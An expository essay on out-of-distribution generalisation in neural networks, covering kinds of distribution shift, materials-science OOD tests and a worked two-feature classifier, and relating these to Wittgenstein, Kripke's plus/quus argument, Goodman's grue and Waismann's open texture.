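# How learned models' concepts generalise beyond the training distribution

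## What it means for a learned concept to reach beyond its training data

A system generalises a concept when it applies a category learned from examples to cases outside those examples. A neural network trained on labelled photographs of dogs and other animals will return an answer for any photograph, however little it resembles the training photographs. The photograph could show a dog in a raincoat, a wolf cub or a robot toy. Generalisation matters in machine learning because systems in use keep receiving inputs unlike those they trained on. Philosophy has an older form of the problem, because people also learn words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new things.

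### Training, concepts and extensions

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights start out more or less random. In supervised training, the network is given examples that people have labelled, but no definition of a label such as "dog". A formula called the loss scores the errors in the network's answers, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. According to Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a network trained this way approximates a conditional probability, which is how likely each label is given the input.

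A learned concept is whatever in a trained system distinguishes cases that belong to a category from cases that do not. This definition is deliberately minimal. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) similarly ties concepts to abilities, without requiring consciousness or mental states.

The extension of a concept is the set of all cases to which it correctly applies, so the extension of "dog" includes dogs that nobody has photographed. A training set contains only part of a concept's extension. Räz observes that the people who label the instances already understand the concept's meaning, but the network does not receive that understanding. The instances alone do not determine the meaning. For example, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane, and if every shiny tube in the data happens to be an aeroplane,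 the labels do not distinguish the two concepts.

### In and out of distribution

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. Its support is, roughly, the region where examples can occur. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the standard definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood around it has positive probability.

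Data is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from any distribution other than the training one, which is a very weak condition. A clinic whose patients are slightly older than those in the training records meets it, even though any of those patients might have appeared in the records. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) therefore reserves the word "extrapolation" for test cases outside the support, the set of inputs the training distribution can produce. An example is an object of a size absent from a grasping robot's training data. Another definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. But *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that when data vary in very many dimensions, even generalising to new examples from the same distribution requires going outside the hull, so leaving the hull cannot by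 itself explain why models fail.

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests of models that predict properties of crystals, such as formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability. Each test removed a whole group of materials from the training data, such as every compound containing magnesium, then tested the model on that group. All the tests were out-of-distribution (OOD) by construction, but most turned out to be easy. On one database, a network designed for crystal structures scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, in 85% of the tests that left out a single element.

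The researchers then looked at where the test materials lay in the models' representation spaces, the numerical descriptions from which the models make their predictions. When the test set consisted of structures with five or more elements, 92% of it lay in regions that the training data covered well, although earlier work had presented success on such structures as an emergent ability. When oxygen was left out of the training data, 87% of the oxygen compounds in one database lay outside those regions, and the score for them was close to 0. In a similar test that left hydrogen out of another database, enlarging the training set from ten thousand to a million entries made the average error on hydrogen compounds about five times larger.

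Li and colleagues call a test set statistically out-of-distribution (OOD) when the distribution of some attribute differs from that of the training data, and representationally OOD when its cases lie outside the region the training data occupies in representation space. The boundary of that region is somewhat arbitrary, since it is set by a density threshold in a two-dimensional projection, and density only loosely predicted the error on individual materials. The boundary also depends on how the elements are described. Most of the models described an element by properties such as electronegativity, which places magnesium near chemically similar elements. A language model that received element names as bare tokens did worst in most of the tests that left one element out of training, possibly because its inputs lacked this chemical similarity.

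It is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a large language model because its training text is so vast. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem in a toy setting by training a model from scratch on stories without typos, then testing it on stories with typos in a chosen percentage of the words, so experimenters can control the size of the shift. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Niu and Yin, 2026) found that in full-sized models, inputs engage fewer dimensions of the final layers as the shift grows. Harder tasks have the same effect, so the measure does not isolate unfamiliarity. Visible differences between inputs also do not always produce clear differences in a network's internal activations. In *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), Turkish street scenes produced activations measurably different from those for Indian ones, but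 changing from sleeping to standing cats made no clear difference.

### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the rule from input to label, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. In a label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the typical inputs for each label do not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input should now get a different label. "Concept" here means the labelling rule in the world, which can change without any change inside a model.

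Correlations among features can also break. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a minimal case in which one core feature always determines the label, while a spurious feature agrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. If the rate is high throughout training, a network may come to rely on the spurious feature and make errors when the rate drops. For example, *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) reports an image classifier that correctly classified only 10.90% of waterbirds on land backgrounds. Zhao's case is formally a covariate shift, because the rule linking the full input to the label stays the same. If one counted only the spurious feature as the input, it would appear to be a concept shift, because that feature's relationship to the label changes.

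The usual measure of concept shift averages the gap between the training and new labelling rules across inputs. Chen and Xia show that this average is undefined when some of the new inputs fall outside the training support, because the training rule could assign any labels there without altering the training distribution. They instead pair new inputs mainly with nearby training inputs and compare the labels across each pair. This gives a definite number even when the supports differ, but it uses the training rule at neighbouring points instead of at the new input itself, and someone has to choose the distance measure that decides which points are neighbours.

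### Behaviour, representation and correctness

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) discusses death as a concept whose features no longer always occur together. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably came with it. Doctors then learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, and the patient could be out of bed the next day.

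A network trained on records from the earlier period to label people dead or alive might receive the record of a patient in the middle of a heart transplant.

Suppose a network trained to tell dead patients from living ones is given a patient with no heartbeat but a sound brain. The question of behaviour is what the network outputs. If its last layer relies mainly on heartbeat, it outputs "dead". The question of representation is whether the internal state that tracked death in training still tracks it here. If that state pooled all the usual signs, it now sits halfway between its values for the dead and for the living, and places the patient in neither group. The question of correctness is what the right answer is and what makes it right. The patient is alive, and on the current standard this is because the brain is sound. People can still dispute whether earlier doctors had the same concept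 and an imperfect test for it, or a different concept that medicine has since replaced.

It is easy to produce real networks that share an internal representation but behave differently. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that froze a network's internal representation and retrained only the final classifier several times. For one language model on film reviews, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, while a score for behaviour on altered inputs varied by 0.33 between the retrained versions. The variation was much smaller in other cases, down to 0.06 for one image model on chest X-rays. Examining the representation directly can also mislead. Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear and removing or altering it disrupts the concept's role in the predictions.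 A probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off internal activations, gives evidence about only the first condition.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that a learned concept determines whether it applies to a case only where the regularities in its training data hold. A regularity is any stable relation among features and labels in that data, such as the one between a beating heart and a living brain.

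Once a network is trained, its weights determine its output for every possible input, including nonsense. But outside the training distribution, the training data no longer determine that output. Networks that give the same outputs throughout the training distribution can give different outputs in a new case, and which network an engineer ends up with depends on something besides the data.

Training guarantees that an internal state tracks a concept only while the features the state responds to occur together. When those features separate, the state may still track the concept if training happened to tie it to the feature that defines the concept, but only experiments can show whether it did.

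The most ambitious claim, about correctness, is that a concept has no right answer where the regularities fail. Franklin and colleagues come close to it when they write that all human concepts, except mathematical ones, are collections of correlated features, and that a concept's label fits less well when those features stop occurring together. Yet they also want AI systems to extend concepts in ways that preserve as much of their meaning as possible. That advice makes sense only if some extensions are better than others, and the old correlations alone can't determine which are better, because they no longer hold.

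One can accept the claim about behaviour without accepting the claim about correctness. The transplant patient is alive even if a network's classification of them is an accident of training.

### A classifier with two features

The behavioural claim can be worked out exactly in a very small system. Let a classifier compute

score = a × shape + b × background,

where each feature is either +1 or −1, and let it answer "dog" when the score is positive. In the training data the two features always agree: dog shapes appear on grass (both +1) and other shapes on snow (both −1). The score is then a + b for the dogs and −(a + b) for the rest. Every choice of weights with a + b = 1 therefore gives exactly +1 and −1, and no amount of further data from the same distribution can separate one choice from another. A dog shape on snow scores a − b.

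| a | b | Dog shape on grass | Other shape on snow | Dog shape on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |

Under plain gradient descent, each update changes a and b by the same amount, because the features are equal in every training example. The difference a − b, which is the score for the dog on snow, therefore keeps the value set by the random starting weights. Shape remains available as an input whatever the weights are, so a wrong answer does not show that the information was missing.

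Dog shapes and snow both appear in training, but their combination lies outside the support. Zhao proves that training data alone can't guarantee correct predictions in such regions. Suppose that a set of inputs A has probability zero in training and positive probability in use, and that two possible worlds have the same labels outside A and opposite labels on A. Both worlds produce the same training data, so a learner with nothing else to go on arrives at the same predictor in both. With two labels, that predictor gets each case in A wrong in exactly one of the worlds. If A makes up 30% of the cases in use, the error rate is therefore at least 15% in at least one world.

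The proof's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else constrains the labels on A. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that learned estimates can succeed far outside the training region when the target function is holomorphic. Such a function is so smooth that its values on a small region determine it throughout a connected domain, so assuming this smoothness provides information that the examples lack. It is much less clear whether concepts like "dog" or "dead" have any comparable property.

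In the two-feature case, one extra example would determine which concept the classifier learns. If the training data includes the dog shape on snow with a target score of +1, then a + b = 1 and a − b = 1, so a is 1 and b is 0, and the classifier sorts by shape. With a target of −1, a is 0 and b is 1, and it sorts by background. Both targets can be fitted exactly, so the person who supplies the label must already know which concept is intended. Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue" and Saul Kripke's function "quus" raise the same difficulty for human learners, because they match "green" and "plus" on every case so far but differ on some later ones.

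## The argument that finite examples leave a concept undetermined

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discusses, in sections 138 to 242, how someone who has seen only some applications of a rule can be following that rule and not another. In one example, a teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. Past that point the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote earlier fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". Repeating the old examples won't help, because he got those right. Section 201 states the paradox that a rule cannot determine any course of action, because whatever a person does will fit some interpretation of the rule.

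Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument from these remarks in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it, and Kripke offered it only as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. The argument concerns the meanings of words, but the philosopher Paul Boghossian observed that it would apply to "anything said to possess content, whether it was mental or not" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022).

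### Plus and quus

Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, and 57 is just a convenient one.) Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person has always used "plus" for a different function, quus, which Kripke defines like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quaddition give the same results for every sum the person has done. If the person meant quus all along and wants to keep using the word in the same way, the answer to the new question should be 5. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, he says, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic argues that there is no such fact:

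1. The person's past answers fit addition and quaddition equally well.
2. If the person meant addition and not quaddition, some fact about the person made that so.
3. Someone with perfect knowledge of the person's past behaviour and mental life would know that fact.
4. Even with this knowledge, nobody could point to anything that fits addition and rules out quaddition.
5. So there was no such fact, and the person did not mean one function rather than the other.

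*Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (Wright, 1984) explains why the conclusion also applies to the present. By tomorrow, everything true of the person today will be part of the past, which the argument assumes is perfectly known. If that knowledge can't reveal what the person meant today, there is no fact about today's meaning either. The argument doesn't depend on arithmetic, so the sceptic can repeat it for "green" or "table".

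The argument depends mostly on step 4. An obvious objection to this step is that people learn a procedure for adding rather than a list of answers. To add x and y, they count out x marbles and y marbles, push the heaps together and count the result. But they have also applied "count" only finitely often. Perhaps by "count" they meant "quount", where to quount a heap is to count it normally unless it was formed from two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. Wright gives a parallel case for colours. A speaker may remember having thought that an object never has to change colour to keep counting as "green". That thought helps only if "colour" had its usual meaning, which the sceptic can also question. Any general instruction needs words or symbols, whose meanings can be doubted in the same way.

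According to Kripke, a fact that answers the sceptic must meet two demands. It must determine the right extension, which for "+" means making 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57 and fixing an answer for every other pair of numbers, including pairs too long for anyone to write down. It must also show why the person is justified in answering 125, since the answer would otherwise be an unjustified guess. Almost all philosophers accept the first demand. The second is more controversial, partly because philosophers interpret it differently. Some think meanings must create obligations to use words correctly, while others think a meaning must be able to serve as the speaker's reason for an answer.

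Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, argues that the demand for justification applies to the use of words but not to all mental content. Speaking is usually an intentional action, so a word's meaning should be able to guide it. But intentional action already requires a mind that represents things, so the most basic kind of representation can't itself be an intentional action. One can still ask what makes such a representation stand for tables and not for "tabairs", Kripke's name for things that are either tables away from the base of the Eiffel Tower or chairs found there. If Reiland is right, an account of content at this level, and presumably of a trained classifier's concepts, only has to get the extension right, so several answers that fail for words are worth reconsidering.

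### Induction and grue

The sceptic's doubt differs from David Hume's doubt about induction, which is that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. Someone with Hume's doubt accepts that the sun either will or will not rise tomorrow, and questions only our grounds for expecting it to. Kripke's sceptic grants that the person has a perfect memory and makes no mistakes in arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which "125" may be correct. It is correct in the arithmetical sense because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic never denies. It is correct in the metalinguistic sense only if the person used "+" to mean addition, and the sceptic holds that no fact settles whether they did.

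Most commentators therefore read the argument as being about what facts exist rather than what anyone can know. Hannah Ginsborg has recently defended a reading on which it is about knowledge, and Alexander Miller has replied to her (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, November 2026 revision).

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) presents a puzzle that resembles both doubts. An object is grue if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two statements conflict over emeralds not observed before t, which would be green under the first and blue under the second. The second statement doesn't require any emerald to change colour.

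Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. People treat "green" as projectible but not "grue", and he wanted to know what makes them different. Hume had asked what justifies predictions in general, while Goodman asked why only some generalisations that fit the data are even candidates for prediction. According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025), no solution has wide acceptance after seventy years, and many philosophers doubt that one is possible.

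Goodman takes for granted that "green" means green and "grue" means grue, so anyone who digs up a new emerald after t can see which hypothesis was wrong. Kripke's sceptic asks what made "green" mean green in the first place, and a new emerald does not help answer that. If the emerald is blue, the sceptic will ask whether "green", as the speaker always used it, applies to it.

The puzzles are still connected. Wright points out that the sceptic moves from the claim that finite behaviour fits many interpretations to the claim that there is no rational basis for preferring one of them, and that this step assumes Goodman's riddle has no solution. If some principle makes it reasonable to expect green emeralds, a similar principle might make it reasonable to interpret a person's past answers as addition. The sceptic's argument is therefore no more secure than the assumption that the riddle has no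 solution, though this is a real weakness only if someone can supply the principle.

### Simplicity

Simplicity is the natural candidate for choosing between concepts that fit the same examples, but which definition is simpler depends on the vocabulary. In our usual vocabulary, the definition of quus has an extra clause about 57, and the definition of grue has one about t. Goodman introduced a partner for grue, called bleen. An object is bleen if it is blue and someone observes it before t, or if it is green and nobody observes it before t. The blue/green and grue/bleen vocabularies describe the same objects as follows.

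| Object | In the green/blue vocabulary | In the grue/bleen vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Green, observed before t | green | grue |
| Blue, observed before t | blue | bleen |
| Green, not observed before t | green | bleen |
| Blue, not observed before t | blue | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker "green" is the predicate with an odd reference to a date. The same argument applies to addition. Quus can be paired with a companion function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. A speaker who starts with these two functions has to define addition in two clauses, as quus when both numbers are below 57 and as the companion otherwise.

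In Scorzato's general version of the problem, any theory can be written as one short equation if its author may invent a symbol. Suppose a theory consists of two laws, A = B and C = D. Let Ξ stand for (A − B)² + (C − D)². The whole theory is then Ξ = 0, because the sum of two squares is zero only when both squares are zero. Each further law adds another square to Ξ. Counting hypotheses or symbols therefore can't measure simplicity unless something restricts the choice of language.

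Goodman's own restriction was historical. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more predictions. This describes actual practice well, but the same test would favour "grue" in a community with a long history of predicting with it. Scorzato proposes tying simplicity to measurement. On his view, a theory must specify which quantities count as directly measurable, and an instrument should be able to report each as a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. A rewritten theory counts as equivalent only if it preserves what people can measure and how precisely, and invented quantities such as Ξ generally fail this test. The proposal may help with emeralds, but it's harder to see how it would help with plus and quus, since neither is a quantity that anyone measures.

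Kripke allows that a Martian might find quus simpler, but he sets the relativity of simplicity aside for a more basic objection. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what a person meant only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. Wright replies that the sceptic can't use this denial to block a reply halfway through the argument, because it is supposed to be the argument's conclusion. He seems right, but he is also dissatisfied with the appeal to simplicity, because he thinks people normally know what they mean without having to infer it from their earlier behaviour as its best explanation.

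Others look for the difference in the functions and properties themselves. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others and so more eligible to be meant. James Shaw, partly inspired by Lewis, argued in 2023 and 2024 that a person means addition because it is the most regular and uniform way of continuing the clearly good applications. Shaw uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses and does without Lewis's metaphysics. However, the pupil who wrote 1,004 after 1,000 also thought he was continuing uniformly, so Shaw's argument depends largely on whether the everyday senses are determinate enough to rule out his continuation.

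### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it would shatter if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. On the dispositional view, a person means addition by "+" if they would give the sum when asked. This answers the sceptic's original suggestion, because someone who has never seen 68 + 57 may already be disposed to answer 125.

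Kripke responds that some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing the end of them, so nobody has any disposition to add them. He then redefines quus to agree with addition for every pair of numbers the person could handle, and to give 5 for the rest. All of the person's dispositions, as well as their past answers, fit both addition and the new quus.

Mistakes are a separate problem for the view that meaning consists in what people are disposed to answer. Suppose someone who always forgets to carry answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that this person means addition and gets the sum wrong. On the dispositional view, though, the person means a function for which 28 is the right result, and regular mistakes become impossible. Wright notes that dispositions can be layered, so a person could have an underlying disposition to add that something else regularly interferes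 with. He still sides with Kripke, because he thinks understanding a word is more like a fallible ability to fit one's use to a constraint, and a disposition alone includes no such constraint.

Defenders of the view usually respond that the person would give the sum under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and a large enough brain. Kripke answers that nobody knows what someone with such a brain would do. The person might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. Defenders could stipulate that the person still intends to add, but the dispositions were supposed to explain that intention.

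Simon Blackburn offered a better analogy, a glass on Earth that has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it arrived. He suggested that people may have dispositions about enormous numbers in the same extended sense. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with its physical nature unchanged, but a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add enormous numbers. With such a brain the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody takes this as evidence that the person already has a disposition to become world champion.

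In 2020 Jared Warren proposed a more careful version, based on the answers a person would stably give in the great majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with the person's thinking, as drink or exhaustion would. A disposition is stable if the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. Warren handles enormous numbers by treating complex dispositions as combinations of simple ones. Long addition, for example, needs only a small table of single-digit sums and a habit of carrying, repeated from column to column. This seems the most promising reply to the problem of finitude, because a person can master the whole table. But the repetition has to continue for more columns than anyone could work through, and the sceptic can ask what makes "the same again" the correct description of the billionth step.

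Warren's critics concentrate on the notion of a normal situation. Miller and Olivia Sultanescu argue that someone who gives the sum in clear-headed conditions could still mean a quus-like function and be answering wrongly. To rule that out, the description of normal conditions would have to include the fact that the person means addition. Andrea Guardo asks why the dispositions that exclude mistakes should fix the meaning, when the person equally has a wider set that includes dispositions to make mistakes. This question resembles the original problem of error, and Reiland suggests that it may have been the real motive for that problem.

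Henry Jackman argued in 2024 that Kripke's objections work only against accounts that tie each word's meaning to a single disposition. If all of a person's dispositions together determine what they mean, some dispositions can count as mistakes in light of others. For example, someone who forgets to carry when adding may also be disposed to withdraw their answer after counting out marbles. This helps with errors that a person would correct, but less with numbers about which the person has no dispositions.

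Kripke also considers whether a machine could embody the addition function. A physical machine has limited parts and can break down. If a gear slips and the machine prints 5, that is a malfunction only relative to what the designer meant it to compute, and a designer who meant quaddition might call it a success. Appealing to the machine's program does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the program's symbols. A trained network is similar, because nothing in its weights marks any output as an error.

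### Meaning as a basic fact

Kripke considers two versions of the idea that meaning addition by "plus" does not consist in anything else. If it were a distinctive experience, like a headache, it would be hard to see how having it could settle the answer to a new sum. If it is instead a basic state of its own kind, he finds it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many cases. He calls the second proposal desperate but concedes that it may be irrefutable.

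Many philosophers think Kripke dismissed this view too quickly. Boghossian objects that calling such states mysterious does not show that they don't exist. John McDowell rejects the argument's underlying assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpretation before it can sort cases. Wittgenstein himself says later in section 201 that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation. Miller develops this line in a 2024 book, arguing that to understand "+" is to intend to fit one's use to the standard for addition, and that it is a basic fact about the person that the intention concerns addition and not quaddition.

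Anyone who treats facts about meaning as basic gives up the hope of explaining in other terms why a person's "+" stands for addition. Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2024, on grounds she takes from Kripke, that facts about content do not supervene on physical facts, so two situations could match in every physical respect and still differ in what someone means. Not everyone who treats meaning as basic accepts this.

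### The sceptical solution

Kripke concedes that the sceptic is right about the facts but tries to save ordinary talk of meaning, with a proposal he attributes to Wittgenstein. He replaces the question of what makes "Jones means addition" true with the question of when people may say it. They may say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre, and they withdraw it if he starts answering 5. The practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. Because the practice depends on comparison with other people, the notion of meaning does not apply to someone considered entirely alone.

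Kripke describes when people accept one another as adders, and leaves out any further fact that their acceptance might correspond to. He does not define the correct answer as whatever the community would say.

Wright argues that the position undermines itself. Whether a statement is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. If there are no facts about meaning, it seems that there are also no facts about whether any statement is true, including the sceptic's conclusion. The rules for when people may say "Jones means addition" are also open to the original doubt, because a community has applied them only finitely many times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to any theory on which talk of meaning does something other than state facts. Such talk still has correct and incorrect uses, and something has to determine which are which.

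George Wilson thinks the argument refutes only the idea that speakers fix a standard in advance. In his view, what people mean by a word gets settled over time, so there could be facts about meaning that need not cover every case beforehand. Miller has objected that Wilson's account faces the same sceptical challenge.

### Correction between learners

Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, also gives other people a central role, but holds that there really are rules and that people follow them. He imagines creatures like us who cannot yet follow rules, and asks which ordinary practices would enable them to do so.

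Pettit's account begins with sensitisation. After a few rewards, a pigeon will peck at triangular doors of many colours, and an engineer could build a simple robot that did the same. Both respond to a pattern, but neither can attend to triangularity itself or try to identify it correctly. Joint action adds the ability to attend to a pattern. Creatures who hunt together must be able to think about a kind of animal, which he calls a "tigroo", and not only about the animal in front of them. Even so, each could go on using "tigroo" for whatever prompted them to say it. A hunter who disagreed with a companion could just walk away, and neither would have any reason to think someone had made a mistake.

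Teaching changes this because teachers and learners assume that they are tracking the same pattern. When they disagree, they conclude that something has gone wrong for one of them. Perhaps one stood too far away or is colour-blind. They check with others and usually defer to the majority, but they treat the majority's view as evidence that the animal is a tigroo, not as what makes it one, so everyone could be wrong. If a disagreement never goes away, they may also decide that the property is undefined for that range of cases, as baldness is for some heads.

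This explains how a learner can come to treat an answer as a mistake, which sensitisation alone does not, but it may not answer the sceptic. On Pettit's account, something is red if and only if it would look red to competent observers in ideal conditions, where nothing distorts their view. The sceptic can ask what makes those conditions ideal for detecting red and not some grue-like property, just as critics ask what makes Warren's situations normal. Correction also works only where learners disagree. If they were all inclined to judge a case the same way, or if none of them ever met it, they would have nothing to correct.

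### What follows if the argument succeeds

The sceptic can accept that people trained in arithmetic will go on answering 125 rather than 5, and that a scientist who knew enough about their brains could explain why. Kripke distinguishes this prediction from the claim that a person who means addition should answer 125. The same scientist could predict just as confidently that someone who forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Both predictions would come true, but we ordinarily say that only 125 is correct. If the sceptic is right, no fact about what either person meant supports that judgement.

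## Normal cases and cases nobody foresaw

Kripke's sceptic questions an answer that everyone gives without hesitation, but Wittgenstein also discussed cases in which ordinary speakers would hesitate. Sections 139 to 141 of the *Philosophical Investigations* concern someone who hears the word "cube" and thinks of a drawing of a cube. People nearly always apply such drawings in the same way, so the drawing seems to rule out calling a triangular prism a cube. Under an unusual method of projection, however, it would fit the prism too. Wittgenstein calls the usual application the normal case and says there are also abnormal ones. In section 142 he adds that a word has a clearly prescribed use only in normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes what we should say.

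The chair in section 80 is an abnormal case. Someone says "There is a chair" and goes to fetch it, but it disappears, so perhaps it was an illusion. A few moments later they can see and touch it again, so perhaps the disappearance was the illusion. Then it seems to disappear a second time. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules for deciding if "chair" covers such a case, and whether the word has no real meaning if we don't. The logician Gottlob Frege had held that a concept without sharp boundaries is not a concept. The example counts against this view, because people use "chair" successfully every day without any rule for chairs that come and go.

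### General facts of nature

Section 142 also describes a whole practice breaking down. A shopkeeper prices cheese by weighing it on a balance. Wittgenstein writes that this procedure would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. The stability of cheese is not part of the definition of weight or price, and hardly anyone would think to mention it. Wittgenstein calls such things very general facts of nature, and some of them are facts about people. For example, if people had no characteristic way of expressing pain, our usual ways of talking about pain would also lose their point.

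In *Very General Facts of Nature*, Hertzberg (2007) finds Wittgenstein's conclusion too cautious. If cheese changed size unpredictably, nobody could tell a correct weighing from an incorrect one, so putting it on a scale would no longer count as weighing it. If people, rocks and cups of liquid all behaved like this, the concept of weight would have no application. This seems right if the changes are universal. But Wittgenstein supposes only that they are frequent, so a shopkeeper could perhaps still weigh the lumps that stayed the same for a minute.

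Wittgenstein did not mean this as a causal theory of how people form concepts. He was addressing those who believe that certain concepts are simply the correct ones and that anyone with different concepts has missed something. He says these believers will find other concepts intelligible if they imagine some very general facts being different.

Concepts can depend on conditions that no definition mentions. Nobody teaches a child that chairs continue to exist when the child looks away. Every chair the child encounters does this so reliably that the child never needs a rule for exceptions.

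### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, named this feature of concepts "open texture" in "Verifiability" (1945). His German term meant "porosity of concepts", and the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English one, according to Ogleznev's *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (2022). *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Wittgenstein's work, including drafts of the *Investigations* that Waismann had access to.

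Waismann was arguing against verificationism, the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. If someone says there is a cat next door, a listener can go and look, pat the animal and make it purr. But the animal might later grow gigantic, or be revived after death under conditions where normal cats stay dead. Waismann asks whether we should then call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. He thinks our use of "cat" does not settle the matter, so no list of checks could conclusively verify the original statement.

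Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give a more exact definition. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*. The object only has to be possible, so "cat" has open texture even if no cat ever grows to the size of a house.

Waismann explains open texture by the incompleteness of descriptions. He could describe his right hand by its size, shape, colour and chemistry, and still have more to add. People define a concept by the features that separate it from the alternatives they have in mind, as when they distinguish gold from other metals. Such a definition is enough for their purposes, but it does not settle some cases they did not foresee. For example, a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation.

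Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, point out that this explanation becomes circular if descriptions are incomplete only because the words in them have open texture. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also criticises Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. A person who sees a cat can't be certain that it will stay small, but this is a limit on what they know about the animal, and it would remain even if "cat" had a perfectly precise definition. Open texture requires the stronger claim that people could know everything about the giant animal and still have no settled answer about whether it is a cat.

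J. L. Austin's "Other Minds" (1946) describes a case in which someone has made sure that a bird is a real goldfinch, and then it does something outrageous, such as exploding or quoting Virginia Woolf. Austin thinks we would not know what to say, but we would not say that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. So the earlier claim was not a mistake, even though the word no longer clearly fits.

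Such stories are hard to tell without prejudging which words apply. Wittgenstein once imagined cattle that stood on their heads, laughed and spoke. Hertzberg objects that it is unclear what we are supposed to imagine, since we might not call such a thing a cow, or might not think the words came from it. Anyone who describes the case as "a cow that speaks" has already assumed that the word "cow" applies. Waismann is more careful and asks only what to say about "that creature".

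### How open texture differs from vagueness and from quus

A vague word such as "tall" has borderline cases that people meet all the time. Waismann says that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate this with an agreement to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Speakers can make such a rule because they know where the doubtful cases lie, but with open texture they don't know where the next doubt will come from. A community could define "bald" by a number of hairs and still be unsure about a person with two heads, one of them hairless.

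The boundary between normal cases and cases nobody foresaw is partly a matter of terminology. Stewart Shapiro uses "open" for ordinary borderline cases too, meaning that competent speakers may go either way on them without misusing the word. Imocrante and Zanetti describe his example of 2,000 cards whose colours run from green to yellow in steps too small to see. Speakers may call a card in the middle green or yellow. But if they call card 1,025 green, they must also call card 1,026 green or take back what they said before. So a speaker can go wrong by being inconsistent even where no single verdict is correct.

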